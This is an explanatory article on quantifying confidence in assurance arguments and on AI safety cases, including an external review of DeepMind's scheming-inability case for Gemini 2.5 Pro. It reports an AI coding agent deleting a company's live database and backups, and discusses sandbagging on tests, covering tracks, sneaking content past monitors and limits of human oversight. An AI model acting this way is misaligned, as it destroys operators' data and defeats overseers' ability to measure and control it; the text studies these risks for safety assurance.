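Suppose an assessor gives a claim C a probability of 0.5. The evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The overall probability of the evidence is then 0.6, and seeing it raises the probability of the claim to 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. With logarithms to base 10, the Keynes measure is log 1.5, about 0.18, and the Good measure is log 3, about 0.48.

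Suppose the assessor was already 90% sure of the claim, and the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The assessor is still 90% sure afterwards, but both measures are zero because the evidence has added nothing.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a larger example, which models software tests with an unreliable oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the input probabilities were "plucked from the air". A correct system passes the tests 98.5% of the time, but a faulty one also passes 33% of the time. If the developers first check that the specification is easy to test, a faulty system passes only 13% of the time. Confidence in a system that has passed was already high, so it rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%. Good's measure shows the improvement much more clearly, rising from about 0.47 to 0.87.

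The same model shows that the two measures need different thresholds. Before testing, the system has a 98.5% chance of being correct, so tests can barely raise that probability. Keynes's measure for the original tests is therefore only about 0.004, even though Good's is 0.47.

Assessors don't have to calculate either measure. Bloomfield and Rushby are content for them to ask informally whether the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false, and what would count against the claim. These questions also help assessors choose what evidence to gather. After many successful tests, another success is no surprise, so a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, is usually more useful.

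### Adding up doubts

Once people have judged an argument sound, Clarissa can estimate how much confidence it deserves. Assessors enter probabilities for the evidence and assumptions, and the software combines them to calculate confidence in the top claim. Varadarajan and colleagues favoured a rule called sum of doubts, under which the doubt in a claim (one minus the confidence in it) is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims beneath it, including the side claim.

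If the four claims supporting a parent claim have confidences of 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the doubts are 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. These add up to 0.11, so confidence in the parent claim should be at least 0.89. With twenty claims at 0.95, the doubts add up to 1, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Confidence is that low only in the worst case, where exactly one of the twenty claims must be false. If the claims were independent, multiplying their confidences would give about 0.36.

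Large cases end up with low confidence under either calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an argument where every step has three sub-claims and a side claim, and everything at the bottom has a confidence of 0.99. Under sum of doubts, confidence falls to 0.96 one level up, then to 0.84, 0.36 and finally zero. Yet modern aircraft are very safe. This mismatch arises partly because the rule ignores how the system works. An aircraft's control system repeats its calculations many times a second and has backups, so it can often correct a small error before it matters.

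They accepted such a cautious rule for two reasons. First, it doesn't assume that the claims are independent, which they often aren't. For example, two claims about keeping software tasks apart may both depend on the same operating system. Second, the verdict doesn't depend on the rule's result, since evaluators judge soundness separately.

The numbers are meant to show where more work would help. In the example with four claims, the weakest contributes 0.05 of the total doubt of 0.11, so it is a better target for further work than the claim already at 0.99. Clarissa colours claims green, amber or red using thresholds set by the user. Varadarajan and colleagues show a claim that turns amber although everything beneath it is green, because many small doubts add up. Developers can also use the numbers to decide where cheaper evidence would be enough, much as DO-178C requires less for less dangerous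 software.

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending sum of doubts for general use. Both it and multiplication gave very low results and largely ignored the structure of the argument. Their new method asks why a step has several sub-claims and chooses a formula accordingly. For sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, it works like this:

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Parent's confidence |
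|---|---|---|
| All are needed and the dependence between them is unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply 0.90 by the later confidences, given that the earlier claims hold (0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard | Average, weighted by importance (50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 0.90 |
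| Each independently supports the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

For the same three starting values, the result ranges from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on which row is chosen. The choice of row is also a human judgment, and it can affect the result more than the assessors' estimates do.

Under this method, adding independent evidence for a claim can lower the calculated confidence in it, which shouldn't happen unless the new evidence reveals a problem. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that code has no unreachable parts, static analysis gives 90%, and together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are different enough. If that is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than for testing alone.

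They also reworked an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), about taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires detecting a new kind of cyberattack, updating the safety case and then taking the system offline. The confidences in these three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence overall. Because the estimates already account for each step's dependence on the one before, multiplying them is correct and gives about 22%.

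### Objections to the numbers

All these probabilities are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that different assessors may give very different estimates, which makes the basis of the calculation unreliable. They reply that words can be just as misleading. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead, citing the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

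Psychologists have long reported that people are poor at probability. In a well-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a former student activist, and most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a kinder explanation, that people answer by judging which description the evidence supports better. That would help to justify confirmation measures, but if people report support when asked for a probability, the numbers they enter into Clarissa for the confidence calculation will be wrong.

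The most thorough criticism came from Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined twelve methods, all older than Clarissa, by altering the inventors' own examples, and found that every method could produce implausible results. They also objected that inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing their method in a controlled experiment or against historical cases.

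In their first reply, in 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby suspected that the older methods failed because they used probability to judge both whether an argument was sound and how much confidence it deserved. Assurance 2.0 settles soundness first. They had not yet tried Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but in 2025 they argued that these do not affect their new method.

This answers only part of the criticism, because a method can avoid known counterexamples and still give misleading numbers on a real case. Bloomfield and Rushby support the new formulas with derivations and small worked examples, roughly the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate. A better test would be to have several teams independently assess the same finished cases, then compare their estimates with each other and with the faults discovered later.

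## Using the method on AI systems

For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the usual evidence can justify much confidence, whichever formula an assessor uses. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they also complain that work on AI assurance tends to shift attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", which they think is the opposite of what assurance requires. A model does harm through the people and equipment around it, so nobody can judge how dangerous it is without knowing where it will be used.

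### The system around the model

Aviation regulators already think this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers build such critical systems, in eight simplified steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the people and other systems involved.
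2. State what the system must do.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Build an assurance case covering all of this.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in step 7, even though engineers mostly use simple methods there, such as code reviews and testing. They trace the accidents to failures in step 5. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single sensor could fail.

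Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, because engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour. Foundation models, which are general models that other companies build into their products, make steps 1 to 5 difficult too, because the developer doesn't know what those products will be. Bloomfield and Rushby think the companies building the products have to do the first five steps. They would like safety frameworks to examine some representative uses in detail, as well as possible catastrophes.

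Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in late 2024 that almost none of the safety frameworks they had examined mentioned backup components or layers of protection. The frameworks relied on weak methods such as red-teaming, where people try to make the model behave badly, and dealt with problems by adjusting the model. They likened this to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather assume that the model can fail and put a guard around it. A guard is a simpler, separate component that checks the model's behaviour or keeps the system within a safe range. For example, engineers protect nuclear reactors by measuring temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without monitoring every detail of the core. Engineers can assure a simple guard much more strongly than a model, and further layers can protect the system if the guard fails. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability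 Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that guardrails inside the model are no substitute for a guard because engineers can't assure them either.

In the talk *Assurance Cases*, Robert Stroud (2026) of Adelard gives an example of what can happen without a guard. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in a single command. When someone asked the agent to explain, it accurately listed the safety rules it had broken, but nothing outside the agent enforced them.

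A guard works best where engineers can define the safe range. They can do this for a reactor, and they can easily write a rule against deleting backups. It is much less clear what a guard should check when a model writes code or gives advice throughout a large company.

### The limits of testing

For the most dangerous failures of an aircraft system, the acceptable rate can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Even a perfect record over that time would leave some doubt, because a system that fails twice as often as allowed would still have a 14% chance of running that long without a failure.

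AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would complete the 115,000 years of testing in about six weeks. But the tests would also have to match real use, and someone would have to judge the results correctly. If the tests left out an important situation, none of the copies would be tested in it.

In Assurance 2.0 terms, AI evaluation lacks theories that lead from "something measured to something useful". A developer can measure how often a model fails a test, but needs a further argument about what the model will do in a different setting.

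According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an argument that rules out a danger by design is stronger than one based on probabilities. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. An AI developer can try something similar by arguing that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause harm. This is harder to support because evaluators have to infer a missing ability from the model's failures on tests, whereas engineers can measure fissile material.

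### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. In outline, the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like this:

- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it were misaligned.
  - Sub-claim: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
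    - Evidence: published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - Sub-claim: the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Bloomfield and five others reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reported important gaps.

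Some of the gaps were basic. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has 185,000 employees.

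### Faults in the notation

The reviewers also found that the case broke several rules of CAE. They don't mention ASCE or Clarissa in the paper or its appendices, so the review tests the method and not the software. The right-hand column below is an inference from the tools' documented features, assuming someone had entered DeepMind's diagram in ASCE.

| Fault the reviewers found | Would the tools have reported it? |
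|---|---|
| Argument steps had no side claims | Yes |
| Evidence was attached directly to claims, with no argument step between them | Yes |
| Some defeaters were unresolved | Yes, once someone had entered them |
| Key terms had no precise definition | Probably not. Clarissa can check that an author has recorded a property, but "severe harm" could pass without a threshold |
| One step used "or", which CAE guidance discourages | Probably not, since Clarissa has a rule for "or" steps |
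| The top claim in the diagram was broader than the argument in the text | No |

The last fault matters most. DeepMind's text is about severe harm through scheming, but the top claim covers any severe harm from the model. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable", while the diagram uses the stronger "could not". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad claim deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

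The "or" step is less clearly a mistake. If a model really needs both abilities to cause severe harm, showing that it lacks one is enough. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that both were missing because they doubted that a model needs both. For instance, a model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and one without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

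### Whether human oversight is enough

DeepMind assumes that employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and argues from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past.

They offered two main counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got past ordinary controls, so stealth wasn't needed.

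Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage met the threshold, and it contradicts DeepMind's premise as worded. Both were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a disastrous change, but they don't show that someone could reliably get one past review on purpose. The reviewers briefly mention a third case, at the bank Société Générale, which is closer to scheming because a trader deliberately hid unauthorised deals.

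### What the tests supported

Two of the reviewers examined the test results using the idea behind confirmation measures. They gave ratings in words because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
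| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to cover its tracks after acting covertly, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A model might have failed a third test, about breaking rules over a long task, only because it was bad at planning. The reviewers were inconsistent about the remaining two tests, treating them as almost uninformative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. In one of these two tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

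Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought the suite amounted to about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it uses tools badly. Most tests lasted a single session, so they would not detect awareness that builds up through stored memory.

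Barrett and colleagues say that this exercise forced the two reviewers to look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They still recommend trying it if there is time. Their support for the technique is modest, although the ratings appear among the review's main findings.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the original, to show that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion. They weren't trying to prove that severe harm will happen.

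The first concerns the use of tests. A model might sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly, and a model with good situational awareness would be the most able to recognise a test of that ability and fail it. DeepMind's argument is therefore partly circular. DeepMind acknowledged the problem but used no technique to rule it out. The reviewers also wanted other kinds of evidence, since behaviour alone can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that chose not to use it. They list the lack of a proof against sandbagging as a gap, but probably no developer could have supplied one in 2025.

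The second returns to human oversight. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than reviewers have time to read. Many copies share the same weights, so they may all make the same mistake. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that usually works. If AI also writes the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent.

The third is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Test results for one version may not apply after an update, and a model with access to the test software could interfere with it. Commercial pressure could weaken oversight unless someone has the authority to stop a deployment. The reviewers point out that aviation and nuclear power never rely on product testing alone.

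### DeepMind's side and the value of the review

The reviewers mark ten of their 20 defeaters as ones DeepMind had already named, including possible sandbagging and weaker oversight of AI than of employees. DeepMind also released its tests publicly. It expected the case to hold in the near future despite these weaknesses but didn't explain why the remaining risks were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

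The review may also have held DeepMind to the wrong standard. The reviewers treated the case as support for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether it served that purpose or was research. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the case, which suggests a practical role, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the reviewers, DeepMind meant the case to cover only the models it tested and their immediate successors within four months, and that period ended well before the review appeared. A three-month external review would have to start early to influence such a decision. The reviewers also noted that developers are trying to improve planning and situational awareness, improvements that would make products more useful but could also invalidate the case.

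Barrett and colleagues conclude that even a limited review using a method like Assurance 2.0 can reveal important problems. The review did find problems, but it is harder to tell how much the method contributed. All six reviewers first read the case independently, and between them they noticed many of the faults at that stage. Their success depended on their experience with AI and safety assurance, although they had also studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before. No second team reviewed the case without the method for comparison, and one of the six reviewers had helped to invent the method.

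The first reading even raised points that the structured review didn't develop. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial.

### The debate over frontier AI safety cases

AI safety researchers began promoting safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. In two influential papers, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues justified the idea by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work in safety assurance, reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this is a good reason only if AI developers adopt the techniques that made safety cases work in those industries.

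Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly proposed safety cases that a developer writes after finishing the model, and that argue the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

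Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in notation. In a proposed CAE argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, researchers had placed evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument between them. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. ASCE could report the fault in both, so it might help authors who are new to CAE. Feakins and colleagues are more concerned, though, about missing hazard analysis.

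Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, because the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Counter-cases look similar, and Barrett and colleagues found their own useful. One difference is that the original supporters of risk cases wanted them to replace safety cases, whereas counter-cases only challenge safety cases.

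Some AI safety researchers are sceptical too. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They share the worry about "paper safety", where a document only confirms what its authors already believed.

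The review of DeepMind's case partly supports each side. Because DeepMind wrote out its argument, the reviewers could find the premise about human oversight and attack it, which would have been harder with test results alone. But DeepMind had also identified ten serious doubts, left them unresolved and kept its conclusion.

Supporters of frontier safety cases can fairly say that the field is new and that some of their work already covers more than deployment. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and Hilton and colleagues include steps during development. Feakins and colleagues accept this but want much more detail. They also dispute Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for less capable systems. They think it may matter more as systems become more capable, which agrees with the third counter-case.

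### AI in nuclear plants

Adelard has also studied AI for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear regulator, which published the research in April 2026. Stroud explains that the report considers AI as part of an "AI-modulated system", meaning the AI together with the equipment and people around it. It covers how much autonomy the AI has, how well the rest of the system tolerates its failures, and how automatic protection or human supervisors can intervene. The report also identifies problems that need more research, most of which would apply to AI in any safety-critical system.

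The UK nuclear industry expects two kinds of evidence for complex software. The first shows that the manufacturer followed good practice. The second comes from checks independent of the manufacturer, such as static analysis and statistical testing. Both kinds are a problem for AI, and Stroud asks what would count as good practice and whether independent assessors can do anything beyond black-box testing.
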